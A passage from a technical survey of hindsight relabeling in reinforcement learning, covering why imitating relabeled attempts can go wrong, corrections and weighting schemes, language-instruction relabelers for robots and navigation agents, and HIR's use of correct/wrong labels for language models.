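Randomness also has a simple fix, which is to take the most probable action instead of sampling. Ghosh and colleagues do this when they collect data. In the example, this means always choosing B for $g$, which is optimal. But it works only because the averaged behavior happens to be balanced.

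### When averaging over goals does harm

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) derive the general version of this result in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They cover every method that labels an attempt with something it achieved and then imitates the attempt, whether the label is a position, a score or a sentence. They show that each round amounts to two steps. The first replaces the separate policies for each goal with their average $b$. The second multiplies $b$ by the probability of reaching the goal, which is exactly a Q-value under a suitable reward.

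The second step never makes the policy worse, because it makes good actions more likely. The first step can, and the second is not guaranteed to make up for it. The imitator always does at least as well as the average policy (68% against 50% in the example), but it can do worse than the goal-conditioned policy that collected the data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove by counterexample that imitation can miss the best policy, that a round of it can make the policy worse, and that repeated rounds can make the policy worse every time. A bigger network or more data won't solve this, because the problem lies in the distribution of the data.

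The two-action example shows the decline if the trainer commands $g$ nine times as often as $h$. After the first round, the policy mostly chooses B because most commands are for $g$. Attempts in which B happened to reach $h$ then become more common in the data, so the imitator learns to choose B more often for $h$ too, which makes B even more common. If each round trains only on the latest attempts, success at $h$ falls toward 20%. Average success over all commands rises from 68% to 74%, so a trainer who watched only the average would miss the problem. Always taking the most probable action doesn't prevent the decline, because once B makes up more than 80% of the data, it is the most probable action for $h$ as well.

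Eysenbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small navigation task in which they commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. The imitator learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

Averaging over attempts at different goals does harm when the attempts pass through the same states but the goals require different actions. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to happen more often with many goals, varied starting points and random outcomes. If the attempts pass through different states, there is nothing to average. If they share states and the goals require similar actions, pooling the attempts gives a steadier estimate of what to do.

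### Undoing the average

Someone who needs only one goal can command only that goal. The average then covers a single policy, and repeated rounds lead to the best policy for that goal if every update is exact. For hindsight replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues instead recommended training on several goals even when only one is needed.

For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second network, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, to imitate the same attempts without seeing any goal. It learns the average $b$, so dividing by it removes $b$ from Bayes' rule and leaves something proportional to the probability of reaching the goal. The corrected policy multiplies this ratio by $\beta(a \mid s, g)$, the goal-conditioned policy that made the attempts:

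$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)} \, \beta(a \mid s, g).$$

In the two-action example, each round now multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds go from even to 4:1, 16:1 and 64:1, regardless of the mix of goals the trainer commands. The table gives the resulting success rates when each round uses only the latest attempts and the policy samples its actions.

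| Round | Imitation, both goals equally common | Imitation, success at $h$ when $g$ is nine times as common | Corrected imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 68% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 68% | 43% | 79% |
| Limit | 68% | 20% | 80% |

With more than one step, the ratio isn't quite right, because it reflects the chance of reaching $g$ if the *average* policy takes over after the action, while the user cares about the policy for $g$. To get a guarantee, Eysenbach and colleagues also discard any relabeled attempt whose probability under the new goal differs from its probability under the original one by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. The corrected method is then within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best policy. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.98 and returns between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below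 about 0.0002, which would rule out nearly all relabeling. Their main experiments did not use this filter, so the results support dividing by $\pi_N$ but not the guarantee.

Eysenbach and colleagues ran the correction on the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues had used. On the original tasks, the median improvement was a negligible 3%. When they skewed the data by having the policy that collected the attempts take a deliberately suboptimal action 95% of the time, the median improvement was 149%. It was 62% when they narrowed the range of goals. So imitation did well on the original benchmark at least partly because its goals and actions are spread so evenly. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is easy by accident, and real data are rarely that balanced.

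### Whether to call some states failures

Relabeling can turn every attempt into a success at something, but the trainer doesn't have to use all of those successes. Eysenbach and colleagues compared using all of them with using only some on a one-dimensional track, where they wanted one policy for going far left and one for going far right. In one version, they labeled every state except the start as a success for "left" or "right". In the other, they labeled only the outermost states as successes and the rest as failures. Since nobody commands the policy to fail, labeling an attempt as a failure amounts to discarding it.

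With little data, the strict labels performed worse because they left too few examples, which made the estimates noisy (high variance). With a lot of data, they performed better because they excluded poor demonstrations, such as drifting one step to the left as an example of going far left. Copying many such attempts pulls the policy systematically away from what the user wants (bias).

### Asking for a high score

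A score can take the place of a goal. Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trains a sequence model on recorded attempts in which each step is labeled with a score, the total reward still to come. The model learns which action followed a given state and score. To get good behavior, the user asks for a high score.

This is the same relabeling with "a score of 3" as the goal, and luck causes the same problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates this with a gambling task where one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others can win or lose. To see how a score-conditioned policy goes wrong there, suppose the first gamble gives 3 or −5 with equal probability, the second gives 1 or −5, and the recorded attempts use all three actions equally often.

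When a user asks for 3, the policy always takes the first gamble, because no other action ever scored 3, and it averages −1. When a user asks for 1, the policy takes the second gamble a third of the time, because lucky runs of that gamble produced a third of the attempts that scored 1. The safe action produced the rest, so the average is $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times (-2) = 0$. No request averages the 1 that the safe action guarantees. If each attempt were labeled with its action's *average* score instead, the labels would be 1, −1 and −2, and asking for the highest would always select the safe action.

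The paper's other test case is the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first, so it can always force a win by playing well to the end. It can also try to stack four pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. When this succeeds, the attempt gets the same label as a forced win, and the game ends sooner. An imitator asked for a win will copy the stacking as often as it occurs among recorded wins.

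### Weighting the examples

One response is to keep imitating but give better examples more weight. *Rethinking Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) does this for a learner that has a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones. The paper addresses detours more than luck. When trained on random movements, the plain imitator learned a roundabout route to a target point.

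They multiply the log-probability of each example by

$$w = \gamma^{h} \cdot \exp(A) \cdot \epsilon(A),$$

where $h$ is the number of steps between the action and the state that serves as its goal. The first factor therefore favors short routes. $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over what the policy would normally do for that goal. The exponential (capped at 10) favors good actions, and the last factor is 1 for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. The threshold rises during training until only the top 20% of examples keep their full weight. This matters when several good routes exist, since a policy that averages them may follow none.

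Yang and colleagues recorded random and expert behavior for ten simulated tasks. The score was the number of steps, out of 50, that the agent spent at its goal. These are four of the results on random data, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Weighted imitation | Plain imitation | Hindsight replay | Imitation without relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a target | 44.3 | 30.8 | 45.2 | 1.4 |
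| Reaching with a robot arm | 41.1 | 14.9 | 39.3 | 0.6 |
| Pushing a box | 11.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Posing a robotic hand | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Weighted imitation beat plain imitation on all twenty datasets. The last column shows how much relabeling contributes by itself. Random movements almost never reach the goal they were assigned, so copying them under that goal teaches the policy almost nothing. When Yang and colleagues added the three weights to plain imitation one at a time, each helped, and the two that use the advantage helped more than the discount.

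In the two-action example, exact values would give B an advantage 0.6 higher than A's for goal $g$. The exponential then raises the odds of B from 4:1 to about 7:1, and if the threshold falls between the two actions, it multiplies those odds by another 20. Together, they would nearly remove the flaw. But estimating the advantage requires a value function, which Ghosh and colleagues had removed, and Yang and colleagues train theirs with hindsight goals 80% of the time. When outcomes depend on luck, those goals bias the value function too, so the weights computed from it contain some of the error they are supposed to correct.

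### Learning from the goal that the attempt missed

Imitation also ignores evidence of failure. If an attempt at $g$ ends at $h$, its actions were apparently a poor way to reach $g$, but the relabeled example no longer mentions $g$. Hindsight Experience Replay keeps this evidence in its buffer. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) adds it to supervised learning.

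The network estimates the probability that an action in a given state will lead to somewhere near a given goal, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Training uses two losses. The first, for hindsight goals, moves the estimate for the recorded action toward 1, while a weaker term pushes the estimates for all actions toward 0. The second, for the original goal, moves the estimate for the recorded action toward a measure of how close the attempt ended to that goal, so an attempt that ended far away lowers the estimates for its own actions.

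Measuring closeness is the difficult part, because straight-line distance ignores walls and means very little for an agent that sees only laser scanner readings. Zhang and colleagues train a second network to estimate closeness from the attempts. Two states count as close if they are a few steps apart in the same attempt, and as far apart if they are many steps apart or come from different attempts. The method needs no reward or hand-written distance measure.

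On five simulated navigation and pushing tasks with a limited set of actions, the method matched or beat plain imitation, weighted imitation, two versions of hindsight replay and a related contrastive method. Only this method reliably learned to push an object, which requires reaching the object first. The most informative test removed one loss at a time in a task with an obstacle, starting without any random attempts. The policy got stuck with hindsight goals alone, improved slowly with original goals alone, and did best with both. The loss for hindsight goals dominated early in training, and the share from original goals grew as the policy improved.

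Zhang and colleagues also pretrained the policies to move right whatever the goal. Plain imitation never unlearned this habit, because relabeling turned each movement to the right into a successful example of reaching a goal on the right. Weighted imitation also failed to unlearn it. The new method recovered almost completely, and so did the contrastive method, which never uses the original goal but takes states from other attempts as negative examples. Hindsight replay with deep Q-learning failed even though it trains on original goals. Zhang and colleagues think this is because failures dominated its rewards. These results show that training on the original goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for unlearning the habit.

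The same feedback should help in the two-action example when $g$ is nine times as common as $h$. A policy that has come to choose B for $h$ misses $h$ 80% of the time, and each miss lowers the estimate for B under $h$ until the policy tries A. Plain imitation lacks this correction because it relabels each miss as a success at $g$.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, mostly in simple two-dimensional worlds, with five runs each. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 7.5% of the agent's actions with random ones, their method barely improved during training. They also point out that a miss alone doesn't show whether the cause was a bad action, a disturbance or a goal that was impossible from the start. The effects of disturbances average out over many attempts, but an impossible goal lowers the estimate for every action the agent tries.

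## Instructions in words for robots and simulated agents

When goals are sentences, no formula can compute the hindsight goal from the final state. If a robot arm drops a roll of tape into a bowl, the recorded state contains joint angles and coordinates, or only a camera image, and something has to turn these into "put the tape in the bowl".

Sentences also have an advantage over positions, because different instructions share words. An agent that picks up a blue ball instead of a blue key can learn something about "blue" from the relabeled attempt and use that when it next looks for the key.

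### A teacher that describes the outcome

Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, assume a teacher who describes in words what each attempt achieved. The teacher could be a person, but Chan and colleagues generated the descriptions automatically from the simulator's internal state, so the labels were true. In one environment, based on the video game Doom, the agent gets a first-person view of a room and an instruction such as "Go to the green torch". If it walks to a blue torch, the method stores the attempt in the replay buffer with the instruction "Go to the blue torch" and a reward of 1. It also stores a second copy with an instruction that names an object the agent did not reach and a reward of 0. Chan and colleagues found that training needed these negative examples too.

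With seven objects in the room, deep Q-learning succeeded 8% of the time without the teacher and 80% with it. On combined instructions, such as going to a torch and then a pillar, the rates were about 12% and 97%. The agent also carried out 83% of combined instructions it had never received in training.

To test how much the words mattered, Chan and colleagues kept the relabeling the same but replaced each instruction with an arbitrary code that shared nothing with the others. Success stayed at 80% on single objects but fell from 97% to 24% on combined instructions. When there are many possible instructions, relabeling seems to depend heavily on what they have in common.

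Human descriptions would be expensive, so they also tried switching the teacher off early. The agent learned about as well with descriptions during only the first 1% of training as it did with descriptions throughout. This suggests that the teacher is needed mainly at the start, until the agent succeeds often enough to learn from its own rewards.

A teacher also has to decide whether to describe outcomes that nobody wants. In a second environment, a grid with colored goals and squares of lava, an attempt could end in lava. "Reach red lava" is then an accurate label, but no user would ask for it. With six lava squares, the success rate was 80% when the teacher described these outcomes too, and 63% when the teacher described only desirable ones. Training only on undesirable outcomes also sped up later learning of the real goals, presumably because walking to lava and walking to a goal require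 the same movements. These comparisons used only two training runs each.

### Learning to describe from successes

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019; first called THER) replaces the teacher with a network that learns from the agent's own successes. This network, the instruction generator, trains on the final states and instructions of successful attempts, learning to predict the instruction from the final state. When an attempt fails, the generator writes a hindsight instruction from the final state, and the relabeled attempt goes into the replay buffer next to the original.

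This creates a cold-start problem, since the generator learns from successes and the agent needs the generator because successes are rare. In the test environment, the agent had to pick up one of ten objects in a room, following instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The problem was manageable there because, even early in training, about one in ten of the attempts that ended with a pickup got a correct object. Cideron and colleagues waited for 1,000 successes before using the generator, which by then got about 18% of instructions right.

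From there, better labels led to more successes, which gave the generator more pairs to train on. After 5 million steps, the generator's accuracy was 78%, and the agent did nearly as well as one with perfect labels. Without relabeling, the agent still succeeded only 10% of the time.

If the agent never succeeds, this cycle can't begin. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that the original Hindsight Experience Replay doesn't have this limitation. Their generator also can't produce negative instructions, such as "Do not pick the red ball", or instructions that offer a choice between two objects.

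### Which steps get the new instruction

Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, tried both kinds of relabeler on a simulated robot arm that had to touch one of two objects. When the arm touched the wrong one, either a hard-coded program described the contact correctly or a learned generator predicted the instruction. Their generator takes the sequence of states leading up to the contact as input, whereas HIGhER's takes only the final state.

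The contact happens at a particular step $t$, so the trainer has to decide which steps of the attempt get the new instruction. Röder and colleagues compared three strategies, using the program's labels:

- *Episode* relabels random steps from the start of the attempt up to $t$.
- *Final* relabels step $t$ and the steps immediately before it.
- *Future* relabels random steps from $t$ onward.

The contact gets a reward of 0, and the other relabeled steps get −0.9 instead of the usual −1. *Future* did at least twice as well as *final*, and *episode* did worst.

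The *future* strategy here has the same name as the one in the 2017 work on Hindsight Experience Replay, but it relabels different steps. The 2017 strategy gave each step a goal that the agent reached later, whereas this one gives the instruction to steps that come after the agent has already fulfilled it. The steps before the contact, which the 2017 strategy would have relabeled, belong to *episode*. So although Röder and colleagues say that this result agrees with the 2017 results, it doesn't confirm them. With three runs per setting, it is also hard to say why the later steps were so useful.

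### What a false label teaches

Suppose the arm touches a blue cube but the label is "touch the red cube". If the attempt counts as a success, training links the word "red" to reaching for blue things. One such error does little damage when most labels are right, but if the relabeler always confuses the two colors, the policy learns the wrong meaning.

Cideron and colleagues measured the effect of random errors in the labels. They started from perfect labels and swapped each of an object's four attributes (type, color, shade and size) for a wrong value with a fixed probability. At a probability of 50%, only about 6% of instructions were entirely correct ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$), yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect labels. Even at an error probability of 80%, relabeling was better than no relabeling.

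There are two likely reasons for this tolerance. On average, 1.7 attributes were enough to identify the object, so an instruction could contain an error and still point to the right one. The errors were also random. If blue objects are labeled "blue" half the time and several other colors the rest of the time, "blue" is still their most common label. If a relabeler made the same mistake every time, its errors would not average out.

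How much harm a false label does also depends on how the reward is assigned. The text of HIGhER describes relabeled attempts as successes, but its pseudocode recomputes the reward under the generated instruction. With recomputed rewards, an attempt with a false label would get no reward, so the label would do much less harm.

In the hardest setting Röder and colleagues tested, with 81 possible instructions, the policy's success rate was about 65% with the learned generator, compared with 40% without relabeling and 30% with the program's correct labels. The generator led to better results even though its accuracy on held-out examples was only 70–85%, depending on the setting. The researchers suggest that its varied and sometimes wrong instructions made the policy more robust and reduced hindsight bias, which comes from assuming that the policy would have acted the same way if it had received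 the hindsight instruction from the start.

Their result is weak evidence that false labels help. They did not test this by adding errors to the program's labels, and when Cideron and colleagues ran that test in a different environment, the errors made the agent worse.

### Two questions to a vision-language model

A physical robot usually has no program that knows where every object is, and a weak policy may have no successes to train a generator on. Xu and colleagues use a pretrained vision-language model instead. The policy they train is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Their method, Learning from Hindsight, adds relabeling to group relative policy optimization:

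1. The robot makes a group of attempts (eight in simulation) at the original instruction. If their average reward is below 0.8, the method relabels the group.
2. It picks one failed attempt at random and gives the vision-language model the video, the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. The model must first decide whether the gripper touched anything, by checking whether the fingers closed around an object and whether the object or its shadow moved. If there was no contact, the required answer is "Nothing", and the method discards the attempt. Otherwise the model writes one instruction of under 20 words for what the robot did.
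3. A second query checks *every* attempt in the group against the new instruction. The model compares the first and last frames, goes through each requirement and answers yes, no or unsure, for a reward of 1, 0 or 0.5.
4. The policy trains on both the original group and the relabeled one.

All the attempts in a group need the same new instruction because the algorithm scores each one relative to the others. If only one attempt put the tape in the bowl, the group now contains one success and several failures, so the policy can learn from the difference.

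The second query also limits the damage from a false label. If the robot never put the tape in the bowl, every attempt should get a 0, including the one that prompted the label. But the same model answers both queries, so it can make the same mistake twice, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinated labels remain possible. In one of their examples, the original instruction was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the hindsight instruction was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

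Xu and colleagues tested the safeguards by removing them one at a time. Learning was slower without the object list, the option to answer "Nothing" or the option to answer "unsure".

### Correcting for the original instruction

The robot chose its actions under the original instruction $g$, but the update trains the policy under the hindsight instruction $g'$. The exact correction for the action at step $t$ multiplies one ratio for every step so far:

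$$\prod_{s=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_s \mid o_s, g')}{\pi(a_s \mid o_s, g)},$$

where $o_s$ is the camera image at step $s$. The product accounts for both the choice of the current action and the chance that the policy would have got this far under $g'$.

Such products become useless over long attempts. With a ratio of 0.94 per step, the product shrinks to about 0.002 after 100 steps. In the robot data, the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and about one in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The largest tenth made up 69% of the total weight, so a few actions would have dominated each update.

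Xu and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current step:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. The median of this ratio was 0.94. The ratio corrects for the choice of action in a given situation, but not for whether the policy would have reached that situation under $g'$. The resulting bias is small when the two instructions lead to similar behavior.

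The experiments support the compromise. The exact correction and a rescaled version of it both did worse than training without relabeling. Xu and colleagues also cap the relabeled group's contribution to the update so a few noisy labels can't dominate it.

### Fewer attempts in simulation and on a real arm

In the microwave task, the policy started with no successes, and ordinary training left it at 0%. With relabeling, success reached 60% after 60 updates and 94% by the end of training. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training with the hindsight instructions shuffled between groups, leaving the attempts and rewards unchanged, final success was 0%. The benefit therefore depends on matching each instruction to the right behavior, and can't come just from having more groups with mixed rewards. The corrupted labels in HIGhER did less damage because they still had some connection to what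 the agent had done.

The main simulated test used 40 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that keeps familiar scenes but changes the instruction, for example by naming a different object. Xu and colleagues trained separately on four sets of ten tasks, with four runs each. Ordinary training leveled off after about 30 updates, and relabeling reached the same performance in 6. For three of the sets, this means 384 attempts instead of 1,920. Relabeling also worked better than a learned reward for partial progress on the original instruction. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring the attempts under it or assigning random rewards helped very little.

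The fivefold saving is based on *relative* improvement over each task's starting success rate, so going from 2% to 6% counts as much as going from 20% to 60%. Measured by raw success rate on one of the four sets, the advantage is more modest. After 20 updates, relabeling had reached 29.1% and ordinary training 22.8%. An adapted version of Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), which trains language models to imitate relabeled outputs, reached only 1.5%.

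In the physical robot test, Xu and colleagues first trained a Franka arm on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. They then gave it a new instruction, "put the green container in the bowl". At first it never succeeded, and it often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction was. Relabeling turned these attempts into correct examples of "pick up the tape", which could teach the policy that the word "tape" refers to that object. After 160 attempts, the arm succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% without. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

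Replacing the 235-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 30-billion-parameter one preserved most of the gain in simulation. A bigger limitation is that if the robot keeps failing in the same way, even a perfect relabeler can produce few different instructions. Adding some randomness to the robot's movements helped, but too much made the attempts incoherent.

### Describing the whole route

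"Put the tape in the bowl" describes only an outcome, but "walk past the sofa, turn left at the mirror and stop at the kitchen counter" also describes the route. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) relabel the whole route for agents that navigate realistic simulated buildings.

Training starts from a human-written instruction and an expert's route. The agent sometimes acts on its own and leaves the route, and it learns from the correct action that the expert provides at every step. But the original instruction no longer describes what the agent passes. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second round of learning, in which the agent imitates its own actions under a new instruction. A vision-language model writes this instruction from a video of the agent's route. The prompt includes one expert route with its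 human-written instruction as an example of the style.

Relabeling makes detours less of a problem for imitation, because a path with a detour is a correct example of following an instruction that describes that detour.

Because the descriptions can be wrong, each one gets a weight $\lambda$ in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}}.$$

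The weight comes from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Half of the weight measures how well the average of all video frames matches the whole instruction, and the other half measures how well individual frames match the landmarks the instruction names. Human-written instructions scored 0.52 on average and generated ones 0.32.

The table shows results in buildings not used in training. The last column is the success rate with a penalty for routes longer than necessary.

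| Training | Success | Success with length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No hindsight instructions | 57.2% | 49.2% |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 58.6% | 46.3% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 59.1% | 48.7% |
| CLIP-based weight | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| CLIP-based weight, smaller relabeler | 58.1% | 47.3% |

The agent succeeded slightly more often with the smaller relabeler (3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion) or with a fixed weight than it did without hindsight instructions, but it took less direct routes. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results to noisy or hallucinated descriptions. However, the CLIP-based weights cluster around 0.3, and the comparison doesn't include a fixed weight of 0.3, so part of the gain could come from a better average weight rather than from telling good descriptions from bad ones.

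The score is also poorly suited to catching route mistakes. Averaging the frames discards their order, and checking for landmarks doesn't reveal whether the agent turned left or right. An instruction that lists the correct landmarks in the wrong order could still get a high weight.

On a second benchmark, where instructions average about 120 words compared with 32 on the first, hindsight instructions raised the success rate by only one percentage point. Kim and colleagues think this is because accurate instructions are harder to generate for longer routes.

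*Hindsight Planner* keeps the original instruction and changes the end of the attempt, so it doesn't need to describe what the agent did. In one example, the instruction is to wash a pan and put it away, but the agent leaves the pan on the coffee machine with the tap running. A language model completes the attempt by adding actions to turn off the tap, pick up the pan and put it on the dining table. The planner then uses the completed attempt as an example of how to recover from a mistake. This keeps the mix of goals that users want, but the example is only correct if the added actions would have worked.

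## Labeling a language model's answers as correct or wrong

The shortest hindsight instructions state only how good an output is and leave out what it contains, so they avoid the many errors possible in a description of a whole route. If a model answers a logic puzzle wrongly, its answer fulfils the instruction "Generate a wrong answer to this problem." A program can write this label by checking the answer against the known solution, and the label is true whenever that check is right.

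The drawback is that relabeling a wrong answer trains the model to answer incorrectly, which nobody wants it to do. A robot that grabs the wrong object has practiced a task that a user may later request, and even an agent that walks into lava has practiced walking to a goal. Picking the wrong option in a puzzle exercises very little of the skill needed to pick the right one. Wrong answers are therefore useful only if they teach the model something about correct ones.

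Three methods using such labels appeared in February 2023. HIR labels a model's answers to reasoning problems, Chain of Hindsight puts a good and a bad answer next to each other, and conditional pretraining marks good and bad sentences in existing text. All three used models that were small even then, so their results are now of historical interest, but later work has built on the idea.

### Instruction following as goal reaching

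Zhang and colleagues, who introduced HIR, treat the language model as a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is the instruction. They also call it a "world model", because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. This world is simpler than a robot's because appending a token always has the same result, and the check always labels the same answer to a question the same way. The kind of luck that misleads an imitator in a gambling task is therefore absent.

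### Sampling, checking and relabeling

HIR alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model receives questions from the training set with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It answers at temperature 1, so it picks each token with the probability it computed for that token. A lower temperature would pick the most likely tokens more often, but Zhang and colleagues wanted varied answers, for the same reason that robot learners add noise to their actions.

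During training, a program compares each answer with the known solution. If the answer is correct, the instruction stays the same. If it is wrong, the program replaces the instruction with "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model trains on the relabeled pairs for ten epochs and is then tested on new questions without the program.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to score answers could supply finer labels than correct or wrong, through instructions such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". They tested only the two-label version.

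The trainer also relabels parts of answers. It picks a random position in an answer, gives the model the question, the hindsight instruction and the text before that position, and trains it to write the rest. This resembles the *future* strategy of Hindsight Experience Replay, which labels a step with something the agent achieved later. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a way to give denser feedback, but in their experiments the program checks only the final answer, so every part of an answer gets the same label. The extra examples probably provide practice at finishing an answer from different starting points more than they provide denser feedback.

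### Three losses

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. Minimizing the supervised loss raises the probability of each answer under its hindsight instruction. The entropy loss is lower when the model spreads its probability over several answers, which keeps it from settling on one before it has tried the others. Zhang and colleagues also use label smoothing, which sets the target for each recorded token somewhat below a probability of 1.

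The contrastive loss compares how probable an answer is in different contexts. With $q$ for the question, $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the answer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid q_i, x_i)}{\sum_{k} p(y_i \mid q_k, x_k)},$$

where $k$ runs over all the pairs in the comparison, including $i$ itself. The fraction is close to 1 when the answer is much more probable under its own question and instruction than under the others. Training therefore pushes the answer's probability up in its own context and down everywhere else.

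### One question with three options

Suppose a question has options A, B and C, and C is correct. At first the model gives the options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whichever instruction it gets. It answers A, so the program attaches the "wrong" instruction.

The supervised loss raises the probability of A under "wrong", which doesn't help a user who wants correct answers. It may even do harm, because the network uses the same parameters for both instructions and A could also become more probable under "correct".

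The contrastive loss can prevent this. If the comparison also includes the same question under the "correct" instruction, the term for answer A is

$$-\log \frac{p(A \mid \text{wrong})}{p(A \mid \text{wrong}) + p(A \mid \text{correct})} = -\log \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} \approx 0.69.$$

Lowering the probability of A under "correct" to 0.2 reduces this term to about 0.34. The probability removed from A goes to the other two options. If they keep their proportions, B rises from 0.3 to 0.48 and C, the correct answer, from 0.2 to 0.32. This failure gives no information about which of the two is right, but if the model chooses B in another attempt, the loss lowers B's probability in the same way, leaving C as the only remaining option.

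Under the published formula, a relabeled question gets the "correct" instruction only if some attempt at it succeeded, and in that case the supervised loss already teaches C directly. If the model gets a question wrong every time, there is no "correct" version of it to compare with. The model would have to learn from other questions that "wrong" and "correct" call for opposite answers, and apply that to this one. A trainer could instead add every question under the opposite instruction, but the formula doesn't include this.

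The comparison with *other* questions can also lower the probability of a correct answer. In ten of HIR's twelve tasks, the answer is a letter. If "(A)" is wrong for one question and right for another, the contrastive loss lowers its probability for both, and the supervised loss must raise it again for the second.

A wrong answer also gives more information when there are fewer possible answers. A wrong choice among three options rules out a third of them, while a wrongly sorted list of words rules out only one of a great many orderings.

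### Twelve reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on twelve tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They used 80% of each task's questions for training and the rest for testing. The model was FLAN-T5-large, which Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it separately on each task and compared HIR with three alternatives:

- *Correct answers only* samples answers in the same way, discards the wrong ones and imitates the rest.
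- *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains on the known solutions, which the other methods use only for checking.

The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The averages in the last row are computed from the rows above.

| Task | Untrained | PPO | Correct answers only | HIR | Supervised fine-tuning |
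|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 shuffled objects | 29.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking 5 shuffled objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking 7 shuffled objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33.3 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
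| Date understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Object counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Colored objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
| **Average** | **26.8** | **34.7** | **56.2** | **67.7** | **64.1** |

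HIR scores about 11 points higher than training on correct answers only and about 33 points higher than PPO. The paper's text reverses these two gains, which makes training on correct answers only look weaker than PPO.

The lead over PPO doesn't mean much, because PPO hardly improved on the untrained model in most tasks, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call its performance unsatisfactory. They chose PPO's settings by trying 16 combinations on a single task, and the settings they list allow training to change only two of the model's layers.

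More than half of HIR's lead over filtering comes from two tasks, tracking five and seven shuffled objects. In these puzzles, several people swap balls and the model has to work out who ends up with which. On the other ten tasks, HIR averages about 71%, which is still ahead of filtering at 65% but no longer ahead of supervised fine-tuning on the solutions, at 74%.

The results on the two tracking tasks are also strange. Supervised fine-tuning had the solution to every training question, yet it did no better than random guessing, which would get 20% with five options and 14% with seven. A shortage of correct examples therefore can't explain the filtering method's poor results. Something else in HIR made the difference, and it may not work reliably. With HIR, a smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, scored 36.8% on five objects, where the larger model scored 61.2%, but 68.3% on seven objects, where the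 larger model scored 42.6%. A smaller model is unlikely to be better at the harder version than the easier one. More likely, success on these tasks varies a lot from run to run, and the paper reports a single figure for each with no measure of spread.

### Whether the failures helped

Zhang and colleagues attribute HIR's advantage over filtering to its use of failed attempts. In principle, the supervised loss alone can produce this advantage only through shared parameters, because the correct answers train the model under the "correct" instruction just as they would if the trainer had discarded the wrong ones. Any direct benefit has to come from the contrastive loss.

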